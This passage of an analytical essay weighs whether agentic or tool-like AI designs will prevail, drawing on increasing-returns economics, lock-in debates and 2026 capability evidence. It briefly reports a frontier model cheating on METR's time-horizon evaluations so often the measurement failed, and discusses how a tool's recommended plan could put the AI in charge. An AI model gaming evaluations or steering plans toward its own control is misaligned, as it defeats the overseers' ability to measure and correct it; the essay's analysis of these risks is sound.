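Confidence also varies with distance from the work. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie has argued that people who produce technical knowledge are less certain of it than those who use it, because the producers have seen how messy the experiments were. Critics outside the field are uncertain too, which leaves the users in a "certainty trough" between the two groups. Brown and Michael's interviews fit this pattern, though they quote only a handful of people. A biotechnology researcher predicted that stem cells, the next great hope, would meet the same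 obstacles as pig organs. A kidney surgeon who had watched the earlier hopes fail expected fewer obstacles with stem cells. Scientists can also move into the trough, since they tend to sound more certain when they are raising money.

Most funders are users of technical knowledge in this sense, so they may be more confident than the people who run the experiments. The private doubts of engineers who build agents could therefore be better evidence about whether agents will win than a chief executive's public target.

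Failure doesn't always correct this overconfidence. *Democracy versus innovation* (Pesch, 2019) observes that when a technology fails, its promoters blame a lack of money, too much legislation or a society that was not ready, and their own credibility goes unexamined. If agents fall short of the AI companies' targets, the agents' backers can always ask for another round of investment. Supporters of tool AI can also blame a lack of money, perhaps with more justification, but a lack of money does not show that a design would have worked.

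## When expectations decide which of two designs wins

Investment attracted by a promise can help one technology beat another only if each investment makes the technology better or cheaper for the next investor. Economists call this increasing returns. W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and there are no rules of the road. Drivers don't mind which side they use, as long as most other drivers use it too. At first some drive on each side. Then one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog runs into the road, and before long everyone drives on that side. It need not be the better side, and nobody could have predicted it from the drivers' preferences.

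Many technologies have increasing returns because engineers learn from use. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved quickly once real designs were flying. Compatibility has a similar effect. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gains more from a track gauge when more connecting railways use it. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, has diminishing returns because builders use up the good dam sites first.

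Investment in one AI project probably helps other projects in some ways and hurts them in others. When one company pays to develop a training method or train a researcher, others often benefit later. But more projects push up the price of chips and researchers. Agents and non-agentic designs need much the same chips, so higher prices should affect the choice between them less than shared learning does.

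### Adopters who look back

Arthur developed the island story into a model of two new technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an old one. People arrive in random order, and each must choose immediately. Suppose half of them favour A and half favour B. Each gets a payoff of 10 from their favourite or 7 from the other, plus 1 for every earlier adopter of the technology they choose.

Early arrivals choose their favourites. But if A happens to get four adopters ahead, people who favour B do better with A, since 7 plus the lead of 4 is more than 10. From then on everyone chooses A and its lead keeps growing. One technology or the other is certain to get such a lead eventually. Someone who knew everything except the order of arrival could calculate each technology's odds of winning but not predict which would win. Without the extra 1 per adopter, each technology would end up with about half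 the market.

After that point the market is locked in. Each adoption widens the gap, so a subsidy that would have been enough to change the outcome early on is soon too small.

Expectations play no part in this version, because each person's payoff depends only on earlier choices. That assumption suits a factory owner whose machine has just broken down, but not an AI investor, whose product may take years to reach customers and will benefit from whatever others develop in the meantime. Arthur noted that where future choices matter, a belief about which technology will prevail can fulfil itself even if it has little basis. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the model, adds that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse.

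Technology companies have acted on this theory. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Silicon Valley had embraced the idea of increasing returns by the 1990s, and Eric Schmidt, then at Sun Microsystems, said the company launched the programming language Java "based on Arthur's ideas". An executive who believes that early leads last has a reason to spend heavily on whichever design seems about to take the lead.

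### History or expectations

The economist Paul Krugman (1989), in *History vs. Expectations*, asked whether past choices or beliefs about the future decide the winner when there are increasing returns. He imagined an economy with two industries, one that always pays a wage of 1 and another that pays less than 1 if hardly anyone works in it and more than 1 if everyone does. Suppose the second industry pays exactly 1 when it employs half the workforce.

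If workers gradually move to whichever of two industries pays more today, the starting point determines which one wins. An industry that starts with 60% of the workers ends up with all of them. But Krugman pointed out that workers would move gradually only if moving was costly, and someone who pays to move cares about future wages as well as today's. Those future wages depend on where other workers go. If moving cost nothing, the starting point would not matter, because everyone would go straight to the industry they expected everyone else to choose.

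With moderate moving costs, either industry can win from a range of starting points, which Krugman calls the overlap. Expectations decide the outcome within this range, and history decides it everywhere else. The overlap exists only if the square of the interest rate is less than four times the strength of increasing returns multiplied by the speed at which workers can move. In Krugman's numerical example, with an interest rate of 10% and increasing returns of strength 1, the overlap disappears once the speed falls to 0.0025. At high enough speeds, the overlap covers every starting point.

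Expectations matter more when people are patient and can move quickly. Impatient workers care little about what others will do in ten years. If everyone moves slowly, wages stay near their present level for a long time whatever people believe, so workers may as well choose jobs based on today's wages.

Karp and Paul (2005), in *Friction and the Multiplicity of Equilibria*, describe the link between easy movement and multiple outcomes as a feature of the familiar models of this kind, but it may not hold in general. Adserà and Ray, in *History and Coordination Failure*, found that under some plausible conditions, the benefits of joining a crowd produce multiple outcomes only if there are also crowding costs elsewhere in the economy.

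A company can quickly reassign chips from one AI design to another, but it needs longer to retrain staff, collect new data and rebuild products. Many investors also accept years of losses, which suggests they are patient. These conditions allow expectations to influence which design wins, though that influence shrinks as one design accumulates more money and staff.

### A tipping point for agents

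A simple mathematical model shows how large the effect of expectations could be. Let "tools" mean all non-agentic designs, and let s be the share of AI investment that goes to agents.

- An agent project pays a + ks.
- A tool project pays n + k(1 − s).

Here a and n are what each project would pay if all other investors backed the rival design. The strength of increasing returns, k, is how much more a project pays when everyone else backs its design instead of the rival. The intrinsic advantage of agents is d = a − n, which is also the difference between what the two projects pay when each design gets half the money.

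Each investor is too small to change s and has to choose before knowing it, so the choice depends on the share that investors expect. The two projects pay the same when a + ks = n + k(1 − s), which gives s = (k − d)/2k. If investors expect s to be above this tipping point, each does best by investing in the agents.

For example, if a = 6, n = 5 and k = 4, then d = 1 and the tipping point is 3/8, or 37.5%.

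| Share that investors expect agents to get | Agent project pays | Tool project pays | Investors choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 9.0 | Tools |
| 20% | 6.8 | 8.2 | Tools |
| 37.5% | 7.5 | 7.5 | Either |
| 60% | 8.4 | 6.6 | Agents |
| 100% | 10.0 | 5.0 | Agents |

Investors who expect agents to get 60% of the money expect an agent project to pay 8.4 and a tool project 6.6, so they choose agents. Since everyone makes the same comparison, agents get all the money and each project pays 10. Investors who expect agents to get only 20% compare 6.8 for agents with 8.2 for tools and choose tools, which then get all the money and pay 9. In both cases, no investor would have earned more by choosing the other design.

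Expectations can decide the outcome only if d is smaller than k. If a were 10 instead of 6, d would be 5, and a lone agent project would return 10 even if everyone else backed tools, which would return 9. Smaller advantages still help agents by lowering the tipping point, from 50% with no intrinsic advantage to 12.5% with d = 3. In the base case, tools win only if investors expect them to get more than 62.5% of the money.

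The assumption that every investor is small is unrealistic for AI, where a few companies do much of the spending. A company that controlled 40% of all investment could push agents past the tipping point by itself, whatever other investors expected. It would also keep much of what it learned, so it would depend less on other investors' projects.

Winner-takes-all is also too simple, since it requires all investors and customers to want the same thing. Arthur points out that two cotton-spinning machines, the ring frame and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s because the less efficient mule could handle a wider range of cotton. Tools might survive in the same way in hospitals or courts, where a person has to make the decision anyway. If investors differ, the outcome also changes more gradually around the tipping point, which can produce an S-shaped relation between belief and outcome.

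In this model, past spending also does not seem to explain the move to agents. Until recently most AI in use was non-agentic, so s was presumably low. Investors who looked only at past spending would have compared something like 6.8 with 8.2 and stayed with tools. Either investors expected others to move, or something made agents attractive even while most of the money went to tools. Agents may have had a large intrinsic advantage, perhaps one that grew as language models improved, or they may have benefited from the money spent on tools.

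### Progress that carries over

Spillover, r, is the share of progress on one design that also improves the other. With spillover, an agent project yields a + ks + rk(1 − s), because it also gains from money spent on tools, and a tool project yields n + k(1 − s) + rks. The gap between the two yields is d + k(1 − r)(2s − 1), which is the earlier gap with k(1 − r) in place of k.

| Spillover r | k(1 − r) | Tipping point |
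|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.3% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | None: agents always win |

With r = 0.8, k(1 − r) is 0.8, which is less than d. If all other investment had gone into tools, a lone agent project would return 9.2 and a tool project 9, so agents win whatever anyone expects. Agents' intrinsic advantage, which would matter little without spillover, is now enough to decide the outcome.

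This is a serious problem for the view that expectations made agents win, because chatbots and agents are usually built on the same pretrained language models, so a better pretrained model improves both. If most progress comes from pretraining, r could easily be above 0.75 for a chatbot and an agent built on the same model. It could be much lower for Scientist AI, which would need a different training method and might gain little from work on long tasks or payment systems. Expectations could therefore keep Scientist AI from getting started even if they have no effect on whether agents beat chatbots.

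High spillover also reduces the disadvantage of being the losing design. If all the money goes to agents, a tool project returns only 5 with no spillover but 8.2 when r = 0.8. The forecast that agents will win therefore affects the outcome least when losing would hurt tools least.

That reassuring result depends on spillover being equal in both directions. Suppose 90% of progress on tools carries over to agents, because a developer can add a loop and some permissions, but only 20% of progress on agents carries over to tools. If investors had backed only tools, a lone agent project would pay 9.6 and a tool project 9, so investors would leave tools even if everyone expected tools to win. Once all the money had gone to agents, an agent project would pay 10 and a tool project 5.8. Agents would win whatever people expected, and tools would still fall far behind. This resembles the instability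 argument, which holds that tool AI cannot last because people will turn tools into agents.

### Harm that investors do not pay for

With the base numbers, the forecast that agents will win is good for everyone, because the all-agent outcome has a payoff of 10, compared with 9 for the all-tool outcome. If all investors had expected tools to win, they would have ended up with the worse design.

Now suppose that each agent project also does harm e to people other than its investors, beyond any harm that a tool project would do. For example, the agent might break into other companies' computers. Society then gets 10 − e from each agent project and 9 from each tool project, so the all-tool outcome is better if e is greater than 1. The harm doesn't reduce investors' returns, so they still compare 8.4 with 6.6 when they expect a share of 60%, and the tipping point stays at 37.5%.

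Without spillover, changing what investors expect would be enough to reach the better outcome. Once they had all moved to tools, none would want to go back, because a lone agent project would pay 6, while a tool project would pay 9. With spillover at r = 0.8, a lone agent project would pay 9.2, so investors would return to agents one by one, even if they had all expected tools to win. Reaching the better outcome would then require changing the payoffs, for example by making investors liable for the harm.

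### How light water came to dominate nuclear power

Light-water nuclear reactors may have beaten rival designs because they started early. They use ordinary water to cool the core and slow down neutrons. Some rivals used gas for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons, while others used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water reactors dominate the market although people consider them inferior to other designs. The US Navy adopted light water early and developed it heavily because it wanted an engine for submarines, not the best design for a power station. When a market for civilian nuclear power appeared, light water had a long head start, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready.

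The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International largely agrees. It says that gas-cooled reactors seemed set to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, and it attributes the choice of light-water reactors mostly to factors other than the technology. Governments played a large part in that choice.

But the rival designs also had powerful backers. A history by Bupp and Derian, quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, recounts how Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make gas-graphite reactors the basis of the world's nuclear electricity. France sold the last one to Spain in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered them. By the end of 1975, the Canadian heavy-water design, CANDU, was the only potential competitor left to the light-water reactor.

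Two governments failed to save gas-graphite. Light water may have been better for what buyers wanted, or its head start may have been too long for anyone to overcome. Finding out which would require comparing the designs after equal development. The rivals never got that, so describing light water as "considered inferior" depends on a judgement about what they could have become.

The case is better evidence for the effect of history than of expectations. The Navy's money improved light water reactors whether or not anyone expected them to be used in power stations. Expectations may have mattered later, when electricity companies had to guess which reactors would still have suppliers in 20 years, but this is harder to show.

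### Do better technologies really lose?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with a worse technology when a better one is available. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they agree that early choices can last and that people sometimes regret them, but they found no convincing example of a market failure. To count as one, people must have known, or been able to find out at the time, that another choice was better, and must have had a feasible way to get it but still not done so.

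Liebowitz and Margolis mainly criticize a numerical example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, though B pays more once over thirty people have adopted it. Arthur concluded that everyone would choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if adopters know these payoffs and expect a large market, they will choose B from the start. If early adopters would lose by going first, the owner of B can pay them to do so and recover the money from later adopters. B could still lose if nobody knew the payoffs, but Liebowitz and Margolis would call its loss a market failure only if someone knew, or could have found out, that B was better and still nobody managed to profit from it.

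They also retell the contest between two formats for home video recorders, a popular example of a better technology losing. Sony brought out Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its first cassettes recorded for one hour. VHS used a larger cassette, and the VHS machine RCA began selling in the summer of 1977 recorded for four hours. VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within months, and by 1983 Betamax had 12% of the world market. Reviewers found little difference in picture quality, and the longer recording time outweighed Sony's head start.

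VHS's win over Betamax shows that an intrinsic advantage can beat an early lead even when increasing returns are strong, as they were for home video recorders because people wanted to swap and rent tapes. Expectations still mattered, because VHS buyers had to expect enough other people to buy it too, and its longer recording time gave them an obvious reason to expect that.

*The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 2013) repeats the challenge in relation to the antitrust case against Microsoft, in which lock-in theories played a part. Reactors may be an exception to their argument, because governments made many of the choices about them. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) conclude that claims of lock-in to inferior technologies have no empirical support in private markets, but that less is known about choices made outside markets.

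Their objection has some force here because AI is mostly a private market. A company that was sure it had a better non-agentic design could raise money, subsidise its first customers and keep the profits. The objection is much weaker for harm to outsiders, because a company cannot charge the public for preventing accidents. Companies also cannot fully protect their ideas, since AI researchers publish and change jobs. A company that paid for the early work on Scientist AI might see rivals collect most of the return.

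Liebowitz and Margolis also object that nobody can prove or refute a claim that a losing technology would have been better with the same development, because it depends on what engineers would have learned from research they never did. Arthur had suggested that steam cars might have been better than petrol cars, citing a 1970 NASA study that found a steam engine could weigh about the same and cost no more to fuel. Others say the same of electric cars. This objection is harder to answer, and it also applies to claims that tools would or would not have matched agents with equal funding.

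### What nobody has measured

All the numbers in the two-design model are invented. For AI, nobody has measured the intrinsic advantage d, the strength of increasing returns k, the spillover r, the harm e, or the share of investment that funders expect agents to get. Executives publicly predict that agents will win, but they rarely estimate other people's spending.

Tests of today's systems cannot measure d, because the two designs have not had equal investment. With the base numbers and 90% of the money in agents, the payoff would be 9.6 for an agent project and 5.4 for a tool project. Only 1 of that 4.2 gap is d, the intrinsic advantage of agents. The gap would be the same if d were 4.2 and investment by others made no difference.

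In principle, researchers could separate d from k(1 − r) by comparing dates on which agents had different shares of investment. In the base case, agents would be 1.4 behind at a share of 20% and 1.8 ahead at 60%. Dividing the 3.2 change in the gap by the 0.4 change in share gives 8, which is twice k(1 − r), so k(1 − r) is 4 and d is 1. But this works only if nothing else changed between the two dates. In AI, the pretrained models that both designs use improved enormously over the same years, and a better model may help an agent that has to get forty steps right in a row far more than it helps a tool that gives one answer.

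## Arguments that agents will win whatever people expect

Investors may expect agents to win because agents are better. If agents' intrinsic advantage is larger than k, the strength of increasing returns, agents win whatever investors expect one another to do, and the forecast is accurate but not self-fulfilling.

The main reason for thinking so is the instability argument, that tool AI cannot last. Gwern Branwen gives the fullest version in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It rests on four premises:

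1. As AI gets faster, a person who has to approve each action becomes the bottleneck, and removing that person pays more and more.
2. A system that can choose what to compute, read and test gives better answers than one that can't.
3. An agent can always behave like a tool, so it never has to do worse than one.
4. Some people will use agents, and competition will force the rest to follow.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

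### Ten minutes of work and ten of review

Suppose an AI system takes 10 minutes to draft a reply to an insurance claim, and a clerk takes another 10 to check it. Then the insurer buys a model that drafts ten times faster.

| Arrangement | Drafting (minutes) | Review (minutes) | Total | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, clerk checks everything | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
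| New model, clerk checks everything | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1.8 times |
| New model, clerk checks one reply in ten | 1 | 1 on average | 2 | 10 times |
| New model, no review | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 times |

With full review, the new model makes the process only 1.8 times as fast, and even a model that drafted instantly would only double the speed. This follows from Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. The temptation to drop the review therefore grows as the AI improves. Dropping it would have doubled the speed with the old model, but with the new one it makes the process eleven times as fast.

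Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can make the firm more than twice as fast, and rivals without that person will beat it. Another example is "advanced chess", in which people and chess programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players let the program propose moves and won by choosing well among them. From about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

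The insurance example assumes that a better model leaves the clerk's ten minutes unchanged, but that is often false. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people one of two models and gave them eight hours of working time to make an AI training script run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot on a single task, and the effect may be smaller or larger elsewhere.

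Checking work can also take far less time than doing it, as with a sudoku. Branwen notes, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. With a clerk who checks one reply in ten, the insurer already gets half the speed it would have with no clerk.

Even that much review is worth keeping only if the clerk catches enough costly errors. At $60 an hour, each review costs $10. If one draft in a hundred contains an error that the clerk would catch, the insurer pays $1,000 per error caught, so dropping the review saves money unless the average error costs more than that. If a better model makes such errors once in a thousand drafts, the cost per error caught rises to $10,000. Few wrong letters cost an insurer that much, but a wrong drug dose easily could. The insurer also counts only its own losses, so it may drop the review too early if its mistakes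 mostly hurt other people.

Governments can require review for that reason. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Such pressure isn't always enough, though. Airliners still carry pilots, even though Branwen observes that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents and doubts that pilots who oversee an autopilot make flying safer.

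Many people who use agents also choose to stay involved. Ftrain quotes a study by Anthropic of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which only one turn in a thousand ran for longer than about 42 minutes. The agent pauses to ask for feedback, and users interrupt it. When the study was done, METR estimated that a leading model could handle five-hour tasks, so users may supervise agents less closely now. The premise seems right for fast, frequent work in which mistakes do little harm, and much weaker for work in which one mistake can ruin someone.

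### Choosing what to learn

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from.

Suppose engineers want to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which an alloy cracks. A system that learns from past tests at random temperatures needs about a thousand tests to find the answer to within a degree. A system that picks its own tests can start at 500 degrees, go to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and finish in ten tests. For toy problems like this, reducing the error to ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples but only about log(1/ε) well-chosen ones.

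AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, is a more famous case. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. Then it played against itself and became superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that appear in no human game.

But most of the choices on Branwen's list happen inside the computer, such as how long to work on a question, which examples to train on and how to design the network. The list also includes attention, which lets a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input, and ordinary chatbots depend on it. AlphaGo played itself on a simulated board. Even the alloy tests don't need an agent. The system could print each of its ten requests and a technician could decide whether to run it, which would add little delay.

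So the premise is much stronger for training than for use. Branwen is probably right that systems trained by trial and reward do better on hard problems. A company can train a model that way and then sell only its advice, but the model might well have acquired goals in training, which Bengio and colleagues want to avoid. The premise is therefore a bigger problem for Scientist AI than for chatbots.

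Branwen concedes that agents are harder to build, that training them can take far more computation, and that some of them need more data. Branwen also calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". But Branwen expects the advantage of agents to grow as hardware improves and problems get harder, so the argument is more about how the two designs compare in the long run than about which is better now.

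### An agent that only answers

Branwen offers a "trivial proof" of the third premise. An agent can decide to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool. It therefore does as well as a tool where actions don't help, and can do better where they do.

The proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Even then, it shows only that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, and Branwen acknowledges that a reader might accept the proof and still think the two are equally intelligent. If the agent costs more, people may still choose a tool that does the job just as well.

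The proof also assumes that an agent will act as a tool when a user wants one, but recent agents haven't always kept to the rules. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which the agent should succeed half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure this horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a horizon of about 11.3 hours under one scoring method and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement.

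A bank that wants a model to flag suspicious payments and do nothing else has reason to worry about that record, and may prefer a simpler system that cannot act. But taking away an agent's permissions would not make its advice honest, because a chatbot with the same training could cheat in its answers. The evidence counts against how developers train these models at least as much as against letting them act.

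### A tool's best plan

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a different route from tool to agent. The pressure to become an agent comes from the tool's own output.

Suppose a charity asks a tool AI for the best plan to halve malaria deaths in a district on a fixed budget. A good plan makes full use of the charity's resources, and the most capable of these may be the AI, so the best plan could be to put the AI in charge of the campaign. Even a plan that doesn't do this explicitly might be so complicated that staff have to consult the AI at every step, which amounts to much the same thing. This kind of plan gets better as the AI gets smarter.

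A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carries on, just as Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. A defender of the argument granted that it clearly holds only in a toy setting, and that working out how far it extends to real systems would be a much longer project.

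The argument applies only to systems that search for plans, so it doesn't cover an oracle that gives train times. It could still apply to Scientist AI, because a user could ask which of several plans is most likely to succeed and get the same recommendation that a plan-searching system would give. In each case, though, a person has to accept the plan. Another participant asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. Google Maps has since added features that fill a shopping cart and phone a garage, neither of which required a superhuman plan.

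### Services instead of one big agent

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* disputes that a general agent adds much. Drexler described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design, medical diagnosis and the development of new services. Each does a limited task for a client, and together they can eventually do whatever a single superintelligent agent could do. A client who has these services gains little from also building one system with broad goals of its own, and takes on more risk.

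Human oversight need not slow a development project down much, because people can set its aims and monitor its results without approving each step.

However, Drexler's services include both tools and agents that do a specific job and then finish. He therefore disputes only the need for large, general agents, and his model could include many small ones. An industry that followed it could still put most of its money into agents.

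In 2023 Drexler revisited the model in light of large language models. He thought it still described the world fairly well, since people were using language models to provide many separate services. But he had expected a single system that could do everything to be much harder to build than a set of specialised ones. Language models weakened that argument, because one language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them despite having little need for them.

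### Is the future already written?

Branwen's last premise is competition. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, take this premise to an extreme. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the decision between agents that replace workers and tools that assist them a "false choice". They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way.

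Their main evidence is that inventors often reach the same idea at the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues quote Robert K. Merton, the sociologist who defined the self-fulfilling prophecy, for the view that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science.

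These cases show that a technology tends to arrive soon after it becomes possible. They are much weaker evidence about which of several rival designs people will adopt. Several countries developed nuclear power within a few years of each other, but one used light-water reactors while others used gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors.

For agents in particular, Barnett and colleagues argue that a worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. This example restates the bottleneck premise and has the same strengths and weaknesses.

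The essay also discusses exceptions. Barnett and colleagues say the United States nearly gave up nuclear energy because coal, gas and other substitutes work about as well for nearly the same price. They say no country has cloned people because cloning would take decades to bring any competitive advantage. On their account, only technologies with quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantages, such as nuclear weapons, are unstoppable. By that standard, agents are inevitable only if tools are a poor substitute for them, which is the point in dispute. Someone who thinks advice from a very good tool is worth nearly as much as an agent's work can accept this theory of history and still expect tools to last.

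Critics also dispute the theory. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can choose which technologies to develop faster. Kulveit objects that humanity's ability to coordinate can improve, so past failures are a poor guide to the future. Ilija Lichkovski, as summarised in *Human agency at stake*, argues that accidents can send history down different paths even if every step has a cause. None of these objections shows that agents in particular are avoidable. Barnett and colleagues admit that governments may delay a technology or regulate its use. A delay of ten or twenty years would matter a lot to anyone who thinks that agents are dangerous only until researchers learn to control them.

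### Stopping at tool AI

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, wants governments to impose a delay of that kind. Tegmark (2024) proposes in *The Hopium Wars* that each country allow any AI tool that meets national safety standards, but hold back artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at essentially all mental work, until its makers can show that they can control it. He wants them to show this with numbers, as other industries do; for example, the accepted failure rate for a jet engine is below 0.0001% per hour.

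Tegmark answers the competition premise by arguing that there is nothing to win. In an ordinary arms race, the winner is better off than the loser. But if the first country to build a superhuman AI loses control of it, both countries lose, so each has a selfish reason to stop building it, regardless of what the other does. He also thinks tools can deliver almost everything people now hope to get from AI, including new medicines and fewer road deaths, and that general intelligence would add little for now.

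Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars, which are agents by the definitions used here because they choose and carry out thousands of actions on each trip without asking anyone. His proposal is therefore compatible with agents winning, as long as they are narrow enough to control.

The argument from self-interest also works only if leaders believe that they would lose control. A government that trusts its own engineers would still have a reason to race. One reader replied to Tegmark that the only winning move is agreement, and that countries have been failing miserably at agreements on nuclear weapons and the climate. Still, the proposal exposes a gap in the instability argument, because Branwen's premises describe what happens when each user and company chooses freely, and a safety standard limits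 their choices.

### Agents at work in 2026

Agents have improved fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

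The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

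Agents do much worse when nobody can check the result automatically. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as borderline on this work, while models a year ago were clearly below the bar.

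Results from ordinary workplaces are similar. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models some of its staff's tasks, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard it expects of employees. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early evidence that it cannot yet do so. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times Google's.

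But agents are catching up even on messy work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's. The share of projects on which the best agent matched the professional rose from 2.5% when the index came out to 15.8% with Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

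Scores have risen fastest on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. The best models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). These scores are strong evidence that agents can learn by exploring. But they don't measure how much better agents are than tools, because a tool that only gave advice could not take the test unless a person made the moves.

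A direct comparison would give the same tasks to an agent working alone and to a person who approves each step of the same agent, and measure time, cost and mistakes. The Remote Labor Index compares agents with professionals, and METR's pilot compares people who have different assistants, so neither compares an agent working alone with a person using a good tool.

### Mathematics from a single prompt

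Some of the most impressive AI results of 2026 came from a model that looks like an oracle, in that it produced proofs and people decided what to do with them. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by this unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

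This is tool use by Karnofsky's definition. It also shows how little work review can take, since about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI still had to withdraw three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error.

The training was probably agentic in Branwen's sense. Newsroom America attributes recent gains in mathematics and coding to reinforcement learning, which works well where a computer can check the answer. A model given a single prompt may also try and discard many approaches before it answers. These results therefore support Branwen on how to train a capable system, but count against the idea that people have to let a system act in the world to get the most out of it. They do little to help the case for Scientist AI, whose supporters want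 a different kind of training.

### Why good results don't settle the matter

These scores all reflect past investment as well as agents' intrinsic advantage. GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost 30 percentage points on ARC-AGI-3 when only the setup around it changed. The Center for AI Safety also paired newer models with better scaffolding. Engineers built this supporting software because they wanted agents to work. Equal effort on software that helps people question, compare and check a model's advice might have improved tools too.

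Weak results are just as ambiguous. Agents may do badly at work that needs judgment because such work needs a person, or because companies have so far mostly trained them on tasks whose answers a computer can check. If the second explanation is right, more money could close the gap, and people would then take the result as proof that agents had been better all along.

A fairer test would start with one pretrained model and two equal budgets. One team would train and equip the model to act alone, and the other would train it to advise a person. The teams would then test both versions on the same tasks, including some where mistakes have serious consequences. An AI company that sells both kinds of product could run this test more easily than anyone else. The test would still not measure what Scientist AI could do.

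## Where money, hiring and company roadmaps have gone

AI companies raised $258.7 billion in venture capital in 2025. That was 61% of all venture capital worldwide, up from 30% in 2022, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

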